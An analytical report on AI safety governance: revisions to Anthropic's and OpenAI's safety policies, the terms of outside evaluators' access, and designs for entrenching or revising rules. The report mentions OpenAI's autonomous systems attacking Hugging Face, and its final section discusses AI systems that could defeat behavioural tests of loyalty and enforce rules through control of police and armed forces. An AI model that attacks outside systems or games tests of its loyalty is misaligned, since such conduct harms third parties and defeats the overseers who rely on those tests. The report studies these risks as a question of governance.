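A company's published safety policy is much easier to change than its ownership, so it is a harder test of whether a founding commitment lasts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As its models became more capable, Anthropic would have to meet stricter standards for security and for preventing misuse, and it would pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The board had to approve any amendment after consultation with the Trust.

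The policy went through four revisions in 29 months. Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave the company more flexibility in how it showed that its safeguards were adequate and lengthened the usual interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added and refined thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to.

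These revisions may reflect learning by Anthropic, since a rule about stealing models that no company could meet would have been of little use. But a standard that its author relaxes a week before having to meet it is weak protection. The policy still had a real effect that month. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it was certain that the model required them, even though they cost money and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

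Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the central promise that the company would pause on its own whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for improving safety. It argued that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, that governments had not created the common rules it had hoped for, and that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead.

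Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and told Time magazine that replacing clear thresholds with a general assessment could let danger build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise anyway. The main changes since then were that the models had come closer to the point where the promise might apply, and that Anthropic would have had to give up far more to keep it.

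OpenAI's policies followed a similar course. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both of its leaders resigned. Former staff said the team never received that share. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

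Both companies kept publishing a policy, testing models against it and reporting the results. But they made the parts that could have stopped them from training or releasing a model conditional on what others did. This is roughly what the theory of power would predict, because the people restrained by a self-imposed rule can also amend it. Consultation with the Trust did not prevent any of Anthropic's revisions, though it may have influenced their wording.

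### Terms for outside evaluators

The newest founding choices concern which outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, after disclosures that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

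Two METR reviews show how quickly such terms can change. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had been entitled to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made small changes in response to its comments. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

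By then Anthropic had announced new terms. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and the company reportedly cannot veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). An evaluator can see that material and publish a reasoned conclusion about it.

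The new terms soon produced a public disagreement. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. A related METR report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

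#### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors before signing any agreements. They included giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four study AI safety or how models work internally, but their tasks and terms differ.

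| Agreement | Access | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | One internal report | The whole review or any part of it | The terms, and that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's November review at Anthropic | A private risk report and extensive other data | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
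| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed subjects | Confidential information, including evidence, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that mattered |

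The rules on talking to employees are particularly restrictive. NPR reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

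*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because companies use their most capable models internally before release, and some of the risks that worry evaluators most would arise during that internal use.

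OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz credits the company with choosing capable evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but judges that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. Both points are fair. A pilot with public terms gives outsiders something definite to criticise, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

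The one link to the older structure is the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which will receive the complete report, including the findings on internal models. The committee can stop a release, so it could act on results that the public never sees. The conditions that the attorneys general secured in 2025 may therefore become more important because of an agreement that nobody had in mind when negotiating them.

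#### Money and the power to end the arrangement

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce also refused payment for its pilot. Anthropic pays its other main embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better.

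Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even less independent. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company to invite it back. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people, its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

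Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR's November review is some evidence against the strongest version of the charge, since METR publicly disagreed with its host on an important point. But an evaluator with no legal right to be there can inform the public but cannot make a company pause. The objection about revocation still stands, because the company can decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Ending the arrangement would attract attention, which gives METR some protection as long as people are watching.

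These terms may spread before anyone has tested them for long. Transluce will report its working conditions in a standard format published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Other evaluators can use these reports to ask for better terms, but companies can also use them to offer the least generous terms that evaluators have accepted elsewhere. Transluce's pilot began in early December 2026 and should end in January, around the deadline for the minimum standards under the White House accord. Transluce and OpenAI intend to broaden access after the pilot, in early 2027, but have not agreed on the details.

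## When a hard-to-change design helps and when it harms

OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their safety policies because each company controlled how its own policy could be amended. Entrenchment, which means deliberately making a rule hard to change, would have made their safety promises more believable. It would also preserve founders' mistakes, and people who write rules for AI will probably make some, since they know little about what the technology will do in ten years.

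### Promises that are expensive to break

A commitment is credible when others can see that whoever made it would lose by breaking it. The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe earlier kings as unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628.

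A king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow later, which should discourage him. North and Weingast explain why this is not enough. Suppose that refusing to pay saves the king £100,000 now but costs him £20,000 a year in lost borrowing from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future borrowing is worth

20,000 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = £180,000,

so he pays. In a war that he may not survive, he cares much less about the future. If his discount factor falls to 0.5, the same borrowing is worth only £20,000, and he defaults. Wars were frequent, so lenders could not rely on a king's concern for his reputation.

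After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. It represented people with wealth to lose and had already removed two kings, so its threat to remove a king who broke the new rules was credible. The king also gained, because he could now pay for a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s.

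Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the evidence on interest rates. They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved together with Dutch ones. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. The objection is serious because a fall in rates that takes forty years can have many causes. The sudden growth in debt is harder to attribute to other causes, though the war also gave the government more reason to borrow.

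Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the view that 1688 was a turning point but thinks the most important reform was a time limit. Parliament had granted James II most of his taxes for life. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five. By Cox's estimate, Parliament could end about 76 percent of William's income within a year. Discounted at 10 percent, that threat was worth

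0.76 ÷ 1.10 = 69 percent

of his annual income, compared with 7 percent for James. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and by 1700 they had tripled. In Cox's account, Parliament granted more money because it had to trust the king for less time. If he is right, what made the settlement work was a combination: the need for Parliament's consent was hard to change, but the grants themselves expired often.

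#### Central banks

Modern evidence on credible commitment comes mainly from central banks. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they have agreed to wages based on that expectation, it can create a brief boom by letting prices rise. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain. Letting officials set interest rates without direction from ministers should make the promise of low inflation more believable.

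Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. Reforms that made central banks legally more independent reduced excessive growth in the money supply, but larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. The effect was stronger in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that independence affected inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports an estimate from a European Central Bank blog that an average reform made a bank's inflation target 6 percent more credible after ten years. An independent AI agency might similarly show few benefits until several elections had passed, and politicians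 could undo it after any of them.

Adam Posen's objection resembles the one about popular support for long-lived agencies. In *Declarations Are Not Enough*, Posen (1995) argued that banks dislike inflation and lobby both for an independent central bank and for the policies that keep prices stable. Independence and low inflation would then go together even if the law had no effect, and the law would fail wherever nobody powerful defended it. Nagel (2026), the president of Germany's central bank, accepts part of this. In *Central bank independence*, a speech reviewing the research, he says the estimated effect of independence often shrinks when economists allow for such common causes, though most careful studies still find one. He also cites a study by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan that found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries.

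Governments can also get around the law by choosing who runs the bank. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons. In economies where most changes of governor were political, people expected long-term inflation to be about 1 percentage point above the official target. Legal independence was not linked to these expectations. The findings support Posen's view that a statute needs defenders.

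Whether an entrenched rule holds also depends on the courts. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and held that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, even where a statute requires a reason. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Fixed terms and limits on one party's share of the seats, which Lewis linked to longer agency lives, therefore protect agencies less than they did when he collected his data. Congress could still create an AI commission with staggered terms, but a president could dismiss its members before those terms ended.

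Central banks in most other countries have moved the other way. In *Central bank independence*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) cite a count of legal reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased independence and 7 reduced it. But SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* reports that legal independence tends to weaken when populism rises within a country.

The argument for entrenchment is strongest where a rule works only if other people rely on it. A company may show a government tester its model's worst failures only if it believes that the next government will not use them against it. A secrecy rule that ministers can quickly cancel gives the company little reassurance. The tester's choice of software involves no such promise, so making it hard to change would bring little benefit.

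### Deciding before the evidence arrives

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the main argument against early entrenchment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended choosing options that people could correct cheaply if they proved wrong.

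British road law shows how an early rule can do harm when it stays in place after the technology changes. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. This made some sense for the heavy steam engines of the time. Parliament later dropped the flag but kept the low speed limits until 1896, when much lighter cars were already on sale. An AI rule designed around today's chatbots could become obsolete faster than the 1865 limits did.

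The dilemma does not show that governments should wait. Without a rule, companies build products and habits that can be just as hard to change. Governments can also act late, as they did when they removed lead from petrol after decades of dependence on it, though by then it had done a great deal of harm. An early rule that makes companies report what they find can help regulators learn about a technology sooner. Later decisions are then better informed, so a duty to report is easier to defend at an early stage than a detailed technical limit.

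### An illustration with numbers

A simple model helps illustrate when entrenchment is worth the risk, but nobody has measured its variables for an AI institution.

Suppose that a founding rule is right with probability *q*. It is worth *G* if right and costs *L* if wrong. Later officials review it once and judge it correctly with probability *r*. If they think it is wrong, they replace it with something worth zero. An entrenched rule stays whatever they think, so its expected value is

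qG − (1 − q)L.

If the rule is open to change, a right rule survives with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *r*. The expected value is then

qrG − (1 − q)(1 − r)L.

Entrenchment is better when the first is larger than the second, which simplifies to

[q ÷ (1 − q)] × (G ÷ L) > r ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose the founders have a 60 percent chance of being right and the possible gain and loss are equal. The left side is 1.5. If later officials judge correctly 70 percent of the time, the right side is 2.33, so the rule should stay open. If they judge correctly only half the time, the right side is 1 and entrenchment is better. When *G* and *L* are equal, entrenchment is better only if the founders are more likely to be right than later officials.

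The answer can reverse when the stakes change. If a right rule does five times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the left side rises to 7.5, and leaving the rule open is justified only if the officials would be right more than 88 percent of the time. A ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons might be of this kind, because it would prevent a disaster if needed and do little harm if not. A rule that could block useful medical research for decades would have a much larger *L*.

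The number of reviews also affects whether an open rule does better than an entrenched one. With the first set of numbers, and taking *G* and *L* as 1, an open rule has an expected value of 0.30 after one review, compared with 0.20 for an entrenched rule. After three independent reviews, the open rule's value falls to about 0.195, because a good rule has only a 34 percent chance of surviving all three. This assumes that nobody restores a good rule after discarding it. Even so, frequent reviews by mediocre judges can do more harm than one review by good judges.

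In the model, *r* is a fixed number, but in practice it depends on who chooses the reviewers. A new president appoints the officials who revise a federal framework, and a company's executives revise its safety policy. If the reviewers gain from removing a good rule, *r* can fall below one half. Founders may entrench a rule because they fear such reviewers, but they also tend to overestimate their own chance of being right. If two parties each trust themselves and distrust the other, both will entrench whatever they can while in office.

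People may also disagree about what counts as right. A reviewer might understand the facts correctly and still drop a fairness rule because the government has different priorities, and the model provides no way to decide whose priorities should win.

The model also assumes that a replacement rule is worth nothing. If it is worth 0.2, removing a right rule loses only 0.8 and removing a wrong one gains 1.2. The left side then falls from 1.5 to exactly 1, so officials who are only slightly better than chance should be free to change the rule. Credibility has the opposite effect, because entrenchment itself raises *G* if companies share more information when they expect a rule to last.

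### Designs between the extremes

#### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. This reverses the usual default, under which a law or agency continues if nobody acts. It also shifts bargaining power to opponents, who only need to block renewal.

In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 36 American states had adopted sunset laws, which set expiry dates for agencies, between 1976 and 1981, and that about a third had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and few large agencies closed. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent commission and staff, and has abolished or merged roughly 90 agencies since 1977. This suggests expiry dates work better when someone has the job of preparing the decision, though Texas might have closed some of those agencies anyway.

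Federal sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 2001 Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a deadlock over the federal budget, although few legislators had wanted the protection to end. Congress restored it that November for less than three months.

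The House bill on the American AI centre would expire after five years. The cyber law is a warning that the centre's powers could then lapse because of an unrelated dispute, and companies that know this may share less information. In Cox's account of 1688, Parliament put the expiry date on money that the king badly needed, so he had a strong reason to negotiate before each deadline. The expiry of a small testing centre would put little pressure on a president who did not value it. This contrast suggests that Congress could reduce the problem by making the promise of secrecy permanent and letting only the centre's mandate expire.

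#### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review leaves a rule in force but requires someone to re-examine it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and campaigners have gone to court to make it act. It set the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

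Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons also meet every five years to review it, but their 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The conferences usually need consensus, and nobody can sue the members for failing to reach it, while the American agency can change a limit by itself and can be sued if it does nothing. Two cases cannot prove that this explains the difference, but it is a good reason to doubt reviews that nobody can enforce, such as the one NIST has promised for its AI risk framework by 2028.

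#### Tightening limits without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its first limits were modest, including a cut of about half in CFCs, the main group of chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators expected to learn more, so they created two procedures for change. To add a new chemical, countries must adopt an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, they can make an "adjustment", which normally binds every member six months after formal notice.

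Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on possible substitutes. Members then try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, if majorities of both developing and developed countries agree. In the model, the panels should raise *r*, and the double majority stops either group from controlling the revision.

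The members used the procedure quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end almost all production of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The amendment procedure was slower. Countries agreed in 2016 to add a group of chemicals that warm the climate, but the amendment did not take effect until 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. The world has now phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

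The procedure clearly saved time, but other factors also helped. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they developed substitutes they could sell. Members have always made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a country that lost a vote would comply. New chemicals may also be more contentious than old ones, which could explain part of the difference in speed.

The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold works on the same principle. But the ozone treaty's members agreed on what they were trying to protect and could measure it from the ground and from satellites. AI regulators have no comparable measure of danger, so they could argue at every review about whether the limits need to change.

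### Institutions that AI systems could enforce

All these designs assume that people will eventually reinterpret, neglect or replace a rule. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make that assumption false. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and claim that it would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

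They first argue that a stored AI system could answer detailed questions about its purpose, whereas a written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem. Keeping copies protects the system from damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the data, a majority will be wrong there only about 0.03 percent of the time, and more copies reduce the risk further.

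The system must then remain loyal to its original goals as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy to judge difficult cases, testing working copies often and letting many copies vote. They are less certain about this step than about storage, because they cannot rule out every way a system's values might shift. Finally, the institution must be strong enough that neither foreigners nor its own population can overthrow it. Many past regimes fell because an army changed sides or a leader died, but loyal AI systems would not change sides or die.

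In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant government that trains an AI system to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the police and armed forces. He compares consulting the original copy of that system to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. A court could then overturn an old precedent, as the US Supreme Court did in 2026, only if the founders' system agreed.

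The rulers would not need all this technology at the start. If they could secure power for ten years, they might use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that any of it will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the argument, he puts the chance that an explosive acceleration in AI progress begins within ten years at more than one in three.

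If they are right, past lifespans are a poor guide to institutions of this kind. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need about a 0.00007 percent risk of ending each year, roughly 50,000 times lower than the risk for a typical national constitution. We could not learn from the historical record whether that is achievable, because no past institution could copy its officials.

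The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries and still change their values. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep altering it, and it tends to decay. He thinks permanent lock-in would require one power to take over the world and keep its own values fixed, which he doubts is likely. A reader of MacAskill's summary similarly suggested that several AI-run institutions with conflicting goals might compete, and that the competition could keep changing which values prevail.

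Finnveden and colleagues partly anticipate these objections. They describe what a dominant power that wanted stability could do, without claiming that one will appear. They also weaken one of their own points by citing an estimate that dictators who did not age would hold power only about four years longer on average. The most doubtful part for now is the loyalty of the AI systems, because the proposals for securing it rely heavily on behavioural tests, which a model can defeat if it recognises them.

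None of the AI institutes, standards committees or company trusts that exist in 2026 could enforce its own rules in this way. A milder version could arrive much sooner. A government might staff an agency with AI inspectors trained on the agency's founding mandate, which would not retire, resign or forget their original instructions. Whether this locked in the mandate would depend on who could retrain the inspectors or switch them off. If any new minister could, the mandate would be easier to change than it is with human staff, who can resist or leak to the press. If nobody had that power, it might be impossible to correct a mistake in the founding text.

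Such enforcement would also have benefits. Two countries that distrust each other could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, which would make their promises far more credible than any Parliament extracted from William III. Finnveden and colleagues think the best use of this stability might be to protect a few accepted ways of changing the rules, such as democratic votes, and leave everything else open. The Montreal Protocol has a similar structure, with a fixed procedure and adjustable limits. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to keep options open could end up closing them. An AI system able to protect a voting procedure from everyone else could also override the vote, so the voters would need a reliable way to check its goals before giving it that power.
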